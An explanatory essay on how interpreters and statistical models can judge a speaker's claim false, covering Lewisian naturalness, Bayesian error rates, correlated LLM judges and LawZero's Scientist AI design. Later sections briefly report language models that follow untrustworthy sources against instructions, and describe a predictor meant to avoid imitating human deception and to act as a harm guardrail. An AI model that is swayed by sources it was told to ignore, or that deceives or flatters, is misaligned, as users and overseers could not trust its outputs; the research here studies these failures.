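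This damages Williams's argument, since the arithmetical reading cannot come out best without a common measure. But the requirement is also a problem for ordinary readings. People say "There are seven gold stones" as well as "Stone 3 is gold", and a reading of their whole language has to assign a number to "seven" and a metal to "gold". Its total length therefore includes both mathematical and physical terms, unless someone can define numbers in physical terms.

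Drobňák suggests how the ordinary reading might turn out shorter. A theory can define a term by its connections with other terms, as biologists might define being stressed partly by raised levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol. If a theory linked each number to enough ordinary things, those links would define the number. Such definitions are long because they contain many others. Every referent in the arithmetical reading would need one, but only some referents in the ordinary reading would, which is a reason to expect the ordinary reading to be shorter. Extra layers of particles would also lengthen both readings, so Williams could not use them to lengthen only the ordinary one. But all this depends on definitions that nobody has supplied, and Drobňák doubts that any existing attempt to do without numbers could supply them. The reply shows that Williams has not proved that naturalness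 would favour the arithmetical reading. It makes it plausible that naturalness would favour the ordinary reading, but does not establish this.

Drobňák (2019), in *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories*, had already argued that we cannot use this measure of simplicity to choose between theories of which properties are fundamental. An interpreter needs such a theory to say which readings are natural, so they cannot use the measure to defend their choice of theory.

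### Moving natural properties closer to everyday life

Extra layers of particles count against the ordinary reading only if all the perfectly natural properties are at the most fundamental level. Jonathan Schaffer and others hold that there are also perfectly natural properties at higher levels, wherever there are laws, causes and objective resemblances. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams calls this view macronaturalism. If being gold is a perfectly natural property, "gold" has a short definition no matter how many layers of particles there are below quarks.

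Errors remain fully objective on this view, and the verdict on stone 10 becomes more secure. But chemistry is a favourable case. No science supplies a kind for shoes, or for many everyday verbs and moral words, so an interpreter would still need to define these from the kinds that the sciences do supply. The view also raises serious metaphysical problems. Lewisians usually hold that fundamental properties can vary independently, so there might be a perfect physical copy of a tree that lacked the biological property of being a tree. Biological kinds also have vague boundaries, which would seem to make the world itself vague. And if psychology and linguistics contribute natural properties too, reference might be one of them, and naturalness could no longer help to explain reference in other terms.

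A more modest repair drops the measure of length and takes it as basic that some properties are more natural than others. Being green is more natural than being grue, and being human is more natural than belonging to some list of numbers, whatever physicists find below the level of quarks. But an interpreter has to rank readings of a whole language, not just individual properties. Williams imagines three readings, A, B and C, of a language with three predicates.

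| Predicate | Most natural referent | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

Interpretation A assigns more natural referents than B to two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. The same cycle can occur in elections, where each candidate can lose to another by majority vote, leaving no overall winner. An interpreter could add up numerical lengths, but a ranking alone has no numbers to add. Williams notes that Hansen and Morreau later argued that a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is a problem for proposals of this sort.

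A bare ranking of meanings by naturalness also doesn't settle whether a gain in naturalness justifies attributing one more false assertion to the speaker. An interpreter can use the ranking to choose "gold" over "shiny and yellow", which fits equally well. But "gold or stone 10" fits better than "gold", and to reject it the interpreter has to know how much more natural "gold" is, or else let naturalness override fit altogether. With only a ranking, the interpreter can identify fewer errors, though those errors are still objective.

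### Measuring from the interpreter's own language

Williams also considers keeping the measure but changing the vocabulary, so that an English-speaking interpreter counts connectives in English rather than in a language of fundamental physics. "Gold", "shoe" and "human" then have the shortest possible definitions, and extra layers of particles don't lengthen them. Williams calls this kind of eligibility parochial.

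Under this rule, a speaker is wrong only relative to a language. With the toy scores, an interpreter who measures naturalness in English and gives it a weight above 1 says that the speaker is wrong, but one whose language has a basic word "golt" for gold and stone 10 finds no mistake. The rule gives neither interpreter a reason to change languages.

The rule can also lead an interpreter to find errors that speakers haven't made. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to roughly the things that English speakers call "green", but extend it slightly further towards blue. English has a short word for green and none for the French shade, so an interpreter who measured naturalness by the length of an English description could conclude that "vert" means green and that the French are wrong about the bluish cases. The problem would be worse for speakers in a very different environment, because English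 might have no words for the things around them that mattered most. And if English words are flexible enough, the rule excludes no readings at all, because an interpreter could point to a permuted property, call it "that", and give a crazy reading a very short description.

Williams allows that this might be tolerable if the reference of single words explains nothing and conventions have already fixed the truth conditions of sentences. The interpreter's choice of language then could not change the verdict on stone 10. But where parochial eligibility does affect whether a speaker is wrong, it makes the error relative to the interpreter's language.

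A shared scientific vocabulary might be less arbitrary than English. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work for a Theory of Universals* (2015), try to remove perfectly natural properties from Lewis's philosophy. They start with versions of his account of laws that don't use these properties, and look for a systematic way to extend the approach to his accounts of causation, duplication and reference. Barry Loewer's version uses the standards of science to select a set of laws and a vocabulary together. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender instead let the laws depend on which kinds a scientist chooses to start from.

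If a single best scientific package supplies the vocabulary, an interpreter cannot make the speaker right just by coining "golt". The verdict would still depend on what scientists value in a theory, and people with other standards might reach a different one. If instead anyone may choose the starting kinds, an interpreter could choose golt, and whether the speaker is wrong would again be relative to that choice. Neither version by itself removes Williams's objection. If the package contained only microphysical terms, the definitions of shoes and people would be as long as before. Scientists also use numbers, so the definitions in the arithmetical reading might become even shorter.

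### Why should the natural scheme matter?

Suppose the ordinary reading is correct and "Stone 10 is gold" is false. Shamik Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018) asks why anyone should organise their thinking around natural properties. Sider presents the challenge using invented rivals to naturalness and reference, much like naturalness* and reference*. "Shmatural" properties stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and "shmeference" links words to shmatural properties. If "gold" shmefers to the property of being gold or stone 10, the speaker's assertion is false but "shmtrue", and a realist has to explain why its falsity should matter. The realist can't do this by saying that reference by its nature favours natural properties, since shmeference by its nature favours shmatural ones.

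Dasgupta does not deny that we should prefer natural properties, but he argues that realists, who think the world itself ranks properties, also need this preference to be objectively right. Since they treat naturalness as a purely metaphysical status, they must explain why it bears on what we ought to think. Dasgupta is content with explanations that refer to human beings, such as Goodman's view that we should project "green" rather than "grue" because "green" is the word we have been using. A realist cannot accept that as the full explanation. And whenever a realist offers a different one, Dasgupta can construct a parallel explanation that supports shmatural properties equally well.

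One reply, which Sider develops from remarks by Schaffer, is that this changes the subject. The interpreter asked whether the assertion was true, and shmtruth is something else. Sider thinks a realist must say this eventually, but not yet. P. F. Strawson defended induction in a similar way, by saying that relying on it is part of what "reasonable" means. But people who became more certain with every black raven they saw that the next one would not be black could defend themselves in the same words, using their own sense of "reasonable". If nothing favours our sense over theirs except that it is ours, the defence looks arbitrary.

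Sider's answer extends his treatment of martinis and lithium. A sentence is not objective if its truth value would change under another meaning that is just as natural and could do the same job in the language. "Stone 10 is gold" would be true if "gold" meant "gold or stone 10", but that meaning is less natural, so the sentence is still objectively false. Sider applies the same test to claims about what we ought to do. Perhaps scientists ought to look for simple laws about natural properties because they live in a world where many such laws hold. Someone could define a bent sense of "ought" by replacing the natural properties in that account with shmatural ones. But this "ought" would express a much less natural relation, so it would not make the original claim any less objective.

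Dasgupta could also bend the test, and point out that our obligations are not "shmobjective". Sider replies that only the unbent family of concepts is natural, and that a realist need not convince anyone who is unimpressed by this. People can reasonably believe in the external world without being able to persuade a sceptic, and Sider wants only a position that realists can hold consistently.

By that standard the defence succeeds, but it uses naturalness to explain why naturalness matters, so it gives a doubter no new reason. An interpreter has a more practical reason. A buyer who pays the price of gold for stone 10 will lose money when a jeweller tests it, and learning that the seller's words were shmtrue will not help. Dasgupta can accept this reason because it depends on what people want. Sider would add that buyers who sorted stones in the bent way would be missing something about the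 stones themselves, even if they never cared about it.

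## How can a statistical model infer that a report is mistaken?

A computer program that learns from what people say has no list of natural properties, but its designer can make it favor simple hypotheses and give it an estimate of how often speakers are wrong. The program can then count a report as false even when some odd meaning would make the report true. Simplicity can therefore serve the same purpose here as naturalness, although the two differ because simplicity depends on which words the designer treats as basic.

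### The price of one mistake

The program compares hypotheses using Bayes' theorem. The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was before the evidence came in) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable it makes the evidence). The arithmetic is easier in bits. A probability *p* corresponds to −log₂ *p* bits, so each extra bit halves the probability, and multiplying probabilities becomes adding bits. The most probable hypothesis is the one whose prior and likelihood add up to the fewest bits.

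Suppose that 5 per cent of a speaker's reports are wrong, and that each error is independent of the others. The readings "gold" and "gold or stone 10" agree about nineteen of the twenty stones, so only the report about stone 10 can favour one reading over the other. That report has a probability of 0.05 if the word means "gold", which makes the report an error, and 0.95 if the word means "gold or stone 10", which makes it correct. The second probability is 19 times the first, so the reading "gold" incurs a penalty of log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits, for treating the report as an error.

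"Gold or stone 10" avoids that penalty but takes longer to state. Picking out one stone from twenty takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, and we can allow 2 bits for "or", which makes 6.32 bits. The table also includes "shiny and yellow", assuming that each descriptive word is one of twenty equally likely words and so takes 4.32 bits.

| Explanation of the twenty reports | Extra description | Error | Total |
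|---|---|---|---|
| "Gold" means gold, and the speaker is wrong about stone 10 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| "Gold" means gold or stone 10, and the speaker is right | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |
| "Gold" means shiny and yellow, and the speaker is wrong about stone 11 | 6.32 | 4.25 | 10.57 |

The explanation that the speaker made an error scores better by about 2 bits, which gives it odds of about 4 to 1. If the first two explanations were the only candidates, the program should be 81 per cent confident that the speaker is wrong about stone 10. The error rate and the description length determine how to weigh naturalness against fit, which the earlier toy score left open.

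The verdict depends on both the speaker's error rate and the number of stones. If the error rate were below 1 in 81, or about 1.2 per cent, a mistake would take more bits to describe than the exception, and the program would choose the odd meaning. So a program that assumes too low an error rate will misread the speaker's words instead of finding the mistake. But exceptions take more bits to describe in a larger world. With a thousand stones to choose from, naming one takes about 10 bits instead of 4.32.

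### Saying it twice

Suppose the speaker says "Stone 10 is gold" again the next day. If errors are independent, two of them take 8.5 bits. The odd meaning, "gold or stone 10", still takes 6.32 bits, because the program has to state the exception only once. With this repetition alone, the odd meaning is now favored by between 4 and 5 to 1.

This result assumes that the speaker can go wrong independently in each report. But people who mistake pyrite for gold usually go on believing that it is gold. Suppose instead that the speaker formed one opinion about stone 10, with a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong, and then reported that opinion both times. The false belief adds 4.25 bits, and the second report adds none. Error is again the better explanation by 4 to 1, and would still be if the speaker repeated the claim a hundred times.

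Repetition can then help the program tell false beliefs from slips of the tongue. Suppose the speaker also misspeaks in 1 per cent of reports. After one report, a false belief is about five times as likely as a slip. After two, it is about 500 times as likely, because the speaker would have had to make the same slip twice.

A program therefore needs to represent what causes errors as well as how often they happen, but describing a cause also takes bits. When the speaker calls five different lumps of pyrite "gold", describing five independent errors takes over 21 bits, far more than the 6.32 bits needed for "gold or pyrite". The program could instead use the hypothesis that the speaker can't tell pyrite from gold, which explains all five reports at once. But this hypothesis also has to mention pyrite, and if it takes another 2 bits to say that the speaker confuses the two, it is exactly as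 long as "gold or pyrite".

Background knowledge can break a tie between the hypothesis that a speaker has mistaken pyrite for gold and the hypothesis that the speaker's word covers both. Pyrite looks like gold, so this confusion deserves a higher prior probability than a confusion of gold with granite would. Later retractions also help. Suppose that people who have confused the two minerals retract their claim after 90 per cent of chemical tests, and that people whose word covers pyrite do so after only 5 per cent. A single retraction then favours confusion by 18 to 1. A reading such as "gold, or pyrite before noon" could still explain the retraction without a mistake, but the program would penalise it for the extra connective and for naming the hour.

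### Rules with exceptions

Psychologists have used the same trade-off to model how people learn categories. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) describes a learner who sees labelled examples and must infer the rule behind them. (This is Noah Goodman, not the Nelson Goodman who invented "grue".) A grammar generates possible rules at random by joining simple features with "and" and "or". Long rules take more steps to generate, so they have lower prior probabilities.

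The learner does not have to explain every example, because each one has a small chance of being an outlier that the learner should ignore. If a rule misclassifies *Q* examples, its likelihood is proportional to e^(−*bQ*), where a larger *b* means that outliers are rarer. The 5 per cent error rate for the stones corresponds to a *b* of about 2.9.

One of their examples has nine objects with four features, each either 0 or 1. The rule "the first feature is 0" classifies seven objects correctly and leaves two as outliers. A longer rule, "the first and third features are 0, or the second and fourth are 0", classifies all nine correctly. When *b* is 1, the model gives the short rule a probability of 23 per cent, tied for highest with another one-feature rule. When *b* is 6, the longer rule is the most probable at about 6 per cent, and the short rule has 3 per cent.

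The model closely matches how people classify objects. When people learned these nine examples and then classified them along with seven new objects, the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in their average answers (R² = 0.98), with *b* as its only adjustable parameter. The best rival model did equally well but had more parameters. In a new experiment, 47 students saw a few drawings of amoeba-like creatures with seven features and then classified all 128 possible creatures. With its parameters fitted to each student's answers, the model's probabilities closely matched how often students said "yes" (R² = 0.97). Most students seemed to use rules with one or two features.

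These results show that people tolerate exceptions for the sake of a simple rule, but not that the exceptions are false. An outlier is just an example that the learner leaves unexplained. The model also has the problem with repetition. Showing it the same examples *N* times has the same effect as multiplying *b* by *N*, so it gradually stops treating any of them as outliers. Goodman and colleagues found that this fits human learning, in which people start with simple rules and move to more complicated and accurate ones. Learning the exceptions is sensible when an experimenter has assigned the labels correctly, but a pupil whose teacher kept calling stone 10 "gold" would learn the teacher's mistake as part of the rule.

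The model's success also depends on the features it starts with. If the modellers had replaced two measurements, such as height and width, with their sum and difference, some simple rules would have become complicated. Goodman and colleagues compare this to the puzzle about "grue". They also cite two categories that differ only by a 45-degree rotation of the features, one of which people learn considerably more easily. The model also learns that one more easily, but only because the modellers gave it features that people notice. So its prior describes how people tend to sort things, which may or may not match natural properties.

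According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), such Bayesian models have far outperformed accounts of human rule learning based on similarity or prototypes. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) still uses the 2008 model as a baseline. It draws a million rules from the grammar and merges those that pick out the same objects. Each set of objects has a prior probability equal to the share of the million rules that produced it, so sets with short descriptions get higher priors. Under the paper's two settings for outliers, the chance that a label contradicts the true rule is about 6 per cent or about 0.5 per cent. The threshold for the stones is 1.2 per cent, so the speaker would count as wrong at the higher setting and right at the lower one.

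### Estimating error rates without the answers

So far the error rate has been an assumption, but Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate it from the reports themselves. Their problem came from medicine, where several observers may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

In their model, each case has a true label that nobody observes. Each reporter has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance that the reporter will answer *c* when the truth is *l*. The program has to estimate the true labels and the tables together, which it does by alternating between two steps:

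1. Using the current estimate of each reporter's error rates, calculate how probable each possible label is for each case.
2. Using those probabilities as if they were partial answers, recalculate each reporter's error rates.

The program can start with the majority answer for each case and repeat the steps until the estimates stabilize. Someone who often disagrees with otherwise reliable reporters gets a higher error rate, and their later answers count for less.

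The program can therefore favour a minority's answer over the majority's. Suppose three people have judged many stones, and the program estimates that Ada is right 95 per cent of the time and Ben and Carla 70 per cent each. Ada says a stone is not gold, and the other two say it is. Ada's answer favours "not gold" by 19 to 1, while Ben's and Carla's together favour "gold" by (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. If gold and other stones are equally common, the combined odds are about 3.5 to 1 for "not gold", so the program infers that Ben and Carla are both mistaken.

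However, the reports alone don't determine which estimated answers should be "gold" and which "not gold". If we exchange the two labels in all the estimated answers and change the three accuracies to 5, 30 and 30 per cent, every pattern of reports is exactly as probable as before, but almost everything Ada said is false. By contrast, the reshuffled meanings in Putnam's permutation argument left the same sentences false.

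To rule out the reversed solution, statisticians assume that reporters do better than chance. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) states this precisely for a method that divides reporters into three groups. In each group, the average probability of giving the correct label must be higher than that of giving any particular wrong one. Individual reporters may do worse than chance, and someone who is nearly always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as useful as someone who is nearly always right, once the program has estimated how often each is right. The assumption is a weak form of charity because it requires reliability only on average.

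Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that the observers use the labels in the same way. If an observer regularly records moderate pain as "severe", the confusion matrix will show it. But the matrix can't show whether the observer has misjudged the pain or uses "severe" to mean something milder. The correction is the same in both cases, so the method can recover the patient's true condition without establishing whether the observer has a false belief.

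### Models that can fit any label

These methods find errors because they restrict the hypotheses they consider. A sufficiently flexible model can fit the errors too, much as an interpreter with unlimited freedom can make every assertion true. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* how easily this happens with neural networks. They replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with random ones. One network still learned the assigned label for every training picture, but it was right on only 9.8 per cent of new pictures, which is no better than guessing.

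In another experiment, they corrupted only some of the labels. The networks again fitted the training set perfectly, and their errors on new pictures rose steadily as the proportion of corrupted labels increased. So the networks learned what they could from the correct labels and memorised the wrong ones. A perfect score on the training set therefore can't show which labels are wrong.

Penalising complexity did not reliably stop networks from fitting the random labels. A common penalty on large weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, stopped one network but not others. Yet the same kinds of network did well on new pictures when trained on correct labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that we can't explain this success by saying that such networks can represent only simple patterns. If they prefer simple patterns, the preference must come from something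 other than a limit on what they can represent.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether language models develop such a preference when their training texts disagree. The models were trained on thousands of mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov then divided the probability a model assigned to the correct solution by the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training texts would score 50 per cent.

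When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 59 per cent, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When every error of a given type followed one consistent false rule, the largest model scored 48.8 per cent, which also shows no preference. The calculation in bits predicts roughly these results, because random errors need separate exceptions, while a model can encode a false rule once and apply it to every problem.

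But a further test went against that explanation. Krestnikov varied how many numbers a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64. If training penalised complexity as Bayes' theorem does, the models should have rejected the longer rules more firmly. Instead, the score fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that the preference depends on the length of the false rule. Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the score was about 55 per cent for random errors but about 44 per cent when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. A designer's calculation of how simple a rule is may therefore not reliably predict whether a trained network will reject it.

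### When the program knows the source

A program might do better if it knew how reliable each source was, and how to use that information is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose an adviser picks the right answer to a four-option question with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The advice multiplies the odds of the recommended option against any other by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). This factor is 1 when *r* is 25 per cent, which makes the advice uninformative, and 0 when *r* is 0, because the recommended option is then certainly wrong.

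*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a test of two reasoning models on 200 such questions each. Both moved substantially towards the recommended answer whether the prompt described the adviser as 25 per cent or 0 per cent reliable. They moved further when the stated reliability was 1 per cent than when it was 5 per cent. The models did not use the stated reliability as the calculation requires.

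Vaguer signs of reliability give similar results. The models in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) did not change their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and responded slightly more to a source's popularity. This may be partly because a user told the models what each source had claimed, so they also had grounds to doubt the user. *The SMeL Test* (2025) instructed models to ignore an untrustworthy source when writing a summary, but the source still influenced 24 per cent of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29 per cent by GPT-4o, both strong models at the time.

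### Reporters who make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's method has a further weakness, which matters more as the number of reporters grows. It assumes that once we know the true label, knowing one person's answer doesn't help us predict another's (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). That assumption fails if the reporters share a false belief. Suppose nine people who learned about minerals from the same bad textbook all call a lump of pyrite "gold". The program would count nine independent errors at 4.25 bits each, or about 38 bits, so it would almost certainly conclude that the stone is gold, even though a single error in the textbook, counted once, would explain all nine reports.

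Language models that grade other models' work can make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority answer should have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but it was right 72 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

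A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy. The "errors" here are disagreements with a human majority, which is itself a set of reports. Some of the judges' answers may be defensible on sentences that people find ambiguous.

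More capable judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses where the better one was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models gave the panel more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three strong judges alone was still more accurate.

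A program can include a shared cause of error in its model. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that two kinds of hidden factor affect judges' scores: the true quality of an answer, and influences such as a liking for long answers. Its method uses patterns in which judges' scores vary together to separate the factors, and it reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent across twelve benchmarks. But the separation does not label the factors, so the program still has to identify which one is quality. By default, it chooses the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, which would be length if the judges agreed more about length than about quality.

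Any system that uses an unobserved variable to stand for the truth has the same difficulty, including the proposed Scientist AI with its "factual latents". Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of answers that people have rated, and Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set for finding shared mistakes. A few chemical tests could do this for the stones, but only if some of the tested stones were pyrite. Testing only stones 1 to 5 would confirm that people who say "gold" are right about those stones, but would not reveal their shared mistake about pyrite.

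## How does the Scientist AI proposal separate claims from facts?

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability. The designers do not want the Predictor to answer as a person would, because people flatter and deceive, and a program that imitates them may pick up their aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system could be both accurate and safe. The safety argument mainly concerns whether training could produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The accuracy argument has to deal with the many false statements in what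 people have said, which is most of what the Predictor would learn from.

### Storing who said what

In the raw text used to train an ordinary language model, "the Sun revolves around the Earth" looks much like "the Earth revolves around the Sun". LawZero's researchers propose rewriting the text before training, a step they call contextualization. This turns most sentences into communication acts, which record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The record that he wrote this is true, even though his claim is false. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence that the company said so, but doesn't settle whether the product is safe.

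Attributing a sentence to its speaker also works when the sentence is not a claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true, but they agree that people have said it. Bengio and colleagues use this to answer the objection that their method presupposes a controversial view of ethics. Their argument for accuracy then applies only to claims that have a truth value.

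The Scientist AI proposal uses a different form of wording, called factual syntax, for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements, and also for hypotheses, whose truth nobody has observed. In the example of the twenty stones, "The speaker said that stone 10 is gold" would be a communication act, a laboratory's reading of the stone's density would be a factual record, and "Stone 10 is gold" would be a hypothesis.

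The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists inferred both from many measurements, but neither is a measurement or a proof. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor need not accept the current consensus. How a statement is classified matters because their mathematics treats every factual record as certainly true. Astronomers who built such a system in 1500 might well have entered "The Sun orbits the Earth" as a verified fact, and no later evidence could have lowered its probability. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors at this stage and recommend checking the data. So far they have specified what the rewriting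 must achieve but have not given an algorithm for it.

### From a flat-Earth claim to a low probability

Whenever a record reports that someone claimed *x*, the system must include "*x* is true" among the hypotheses it uses to explain the record. This hypothesis is a factual latent, an unobserved variable meant to represent whether the claim is true rather than whether anyone made it. Without this rule, the Predictor would get little training on factual wording outside science, because most writing about history, politics or psychology is testimony.

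Bengio and colleagues illustrate the treatment of false claims with a list of frequently asked questions from the Flat Earth Society. In 2025 it stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The system would handle this claim as follows:

1. The rewriting program stores a communication act that names the society as the source and 2025 as the date.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that could explain the record. It has to include the claim itself, and it might add that the society exists to defend a flat Earth.
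3. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these hypotheses, and to the record given that they are true or false.
4. Training adjusts the probabilities so that together they account for all the data, including physical measurements.

Bengio and colleagues expect the claim that the Earth is flat to receive a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the data. The claim can explain some observations. If a flat Earth were accelerating upward, a dropped apple would appear to fall just as it does now. But if the Earth accelerated as a single piece, the measured acceleration would be the same everywhere, whereas it rises from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles.

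The society's statement would hardly change that, as some invented figures show. Suppose the other evidence gives the claim a probability of one in a million, and the society would publish it with a probability of 99 per cent if it were true and 90 per cent if it were false. The society's statement then multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A physics institute would be much less likely to publish such a claim if it were false. If the institute would publish it with a probability of 50 per cent if it were true and 1 in 100,000 if it were false, its statement would multiply the odds by 50,000 and raise the claim's probability to nearly 5 per cent. Each record names its source because the weight of a statement depends on who made it.

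### What makes the variable stand for truth?

The rule ensures that the system has a variable labelled "Stone 10 is gold", but the label does not determine what the variable stands for. Adding "is true" to the label does not help, for the same reason that the speaker could not fix the meaning of "gold" by saying that gold things share a natural property. In the proposal's mathematical model, each variable stands for the truth of its sentence by definition, but in a trained network, what a variable stands for depends on how it affects the network's predictions.

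The variable could track whether stone 10 is made of gold, whether people would call it "gold", or a gerrymandered condition such as whether it is either gold or convincing pyrite. In the last two cases, the variable would be true for stone 10, and the system would never detect the speaker's mistake.

Bengio and colleagues answer with what they call semantic anchoring. They expect the variable to get its meaning from all the evidence it helps to explain, including measurements, paraphrases, translations, statements that follow from it or contradict it, and remarks by people in different times and places. The words that label the hypothesis also appear in the reports, so the most compact way to encode the data is to give them the same meaning in both. A hidden meaning would make the description longer, and would have to make up for the extra length by explaining more. The calculation in bits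 for "gold or stone 10" involves the same trade-off.

The penalty works well against the meaning "gold or convincing pyrite". Gold has a density of about 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and pyrite about 5, so if "gold" had that meaning, "gold is denser than lead" would need an exception. Metallurgists' reports about melting gold and jewellers' reports about hammering it would need exceptions too. This one odd meaning would complicate the explanation of thousands of records from people who never saw stone 10.

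The proposal also assumes that facts about the world will play a central part in the best explanations of testimony, on the grounds that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which in turn cause what people say. If a hundred laboratories report that a compound has a certain property, the simplest explanation is usually that it does. A model that contained only testimony would have to explain each report separately.

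The proposal's remaining assumption about meaning is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. Any ambiguity should appear as uncertainty. If a program puts the odds at 4 to 1 that "gold" means gold rather than gold or pyrite, it should give "Stone 10 is gold" a probability of about 20 per cent, even when it is certain that the stone is pyrite. The proposal treats this as the safe way to err. The system also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, which estimates the harm an answer might cause and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. If one possible reading of a question about harm is dangerous, that reading raises the estimate.

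If the Predictor gave equal weight to every extension that fits the speaker's twenty verdicts, it would give every new stone a 50 per cent probability of belonging to the extension. To give useful answers, it has to treat some readings as more likely than others before the evidence distinguishes between them. Lewis used eligibility for the same purpose.

### Description length in place of naturalness

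Lewis and Bengio's group both prefer simple meanings, but they measure simplicity in different vocabularies. Lewis started from the perfectly natural properties, which do not depend on speakers. Scientist AI's hypotheses are written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and shorter ones have a higher prior probability. English has a short word for gold but none for "gold or convincing pyrite", so Scientist AI's measure is close to the one that Williams called parochial.

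Like that measure, it keeps the descriptions of everyday things short. But a language's vocabulary can also reflect a mistake. Eighteenth-century chemists had a word, "phlogiston", for a substance they thought burning things gave off, and no word for oxygen until late in the century. If a program had measured length in their vocabulary, the false theory of burning might have been shorter. A prior that favours short descriptions does not protect against errors already built into the vocabulary. Enough measurements could still favour a better theory despite its longer description.

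A trained network may also fail to penalise length as the design requires. Krestnikov's language models, for example, did not reject longer false rules more strongly than shorter ones. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only perfect solution is the Bayesian answer, but a real network would only approximate that answer.

The Scientist AI proposal uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from its definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for what it supports informally. The table applies this distinction to the parts of the argument relevant here.

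| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Each reported claim brings a variable for its truth | Required of anyone who builds the system |
| Many kinds of evidence anchor the variable's meaning | Expected, for informal reasons |
| Facts play a central part in the best explanations of testimony | Assumed |
| The Predictor keeps the intended reading open | Assumed |
| The Predictor's answers approach the ideal Bayesian answers | Assumed |
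| Confident answers that the ideal Bayesian answers do not support become rare | Proved, given the previous assumption |
| The Predictor is accurate and covers the intended meanings | Argued informally from the assumptions |

The proved result compares the Predictor with an ideal reasoner that has the same data and the same prior, not with the world. If the ideal reasoner's variable "Stone 10 is gold" followed popular opinion, a Predictor that matched it perfectly would follow popular opinion too. So the proof does not show that the variables stand for truth. That claim depends on the informal arguments about meaning.

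### When a whole culture is wrong

The Flat Earth Society is an easy case because nearly everyone else disagrees with it. Fornasiere and colleagues consider a harder case, where somebody floods the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. They say that in their design, each copy would teach the model more about the people who make the claim, but would not necessarily make the model more likely to accept it.

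To produce this result, the system has to store the copies as communication acts and also account for their common cause. If the Predictor treated the copies as independent, and each one again multiplied the odds by 1.1, 145 of them would raise a one-in-a-million claim to even odds. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would account for the common cause, because a group of people with a shared false belief may explain the statements better than a flat Earth does, given everything else we know about the planet.

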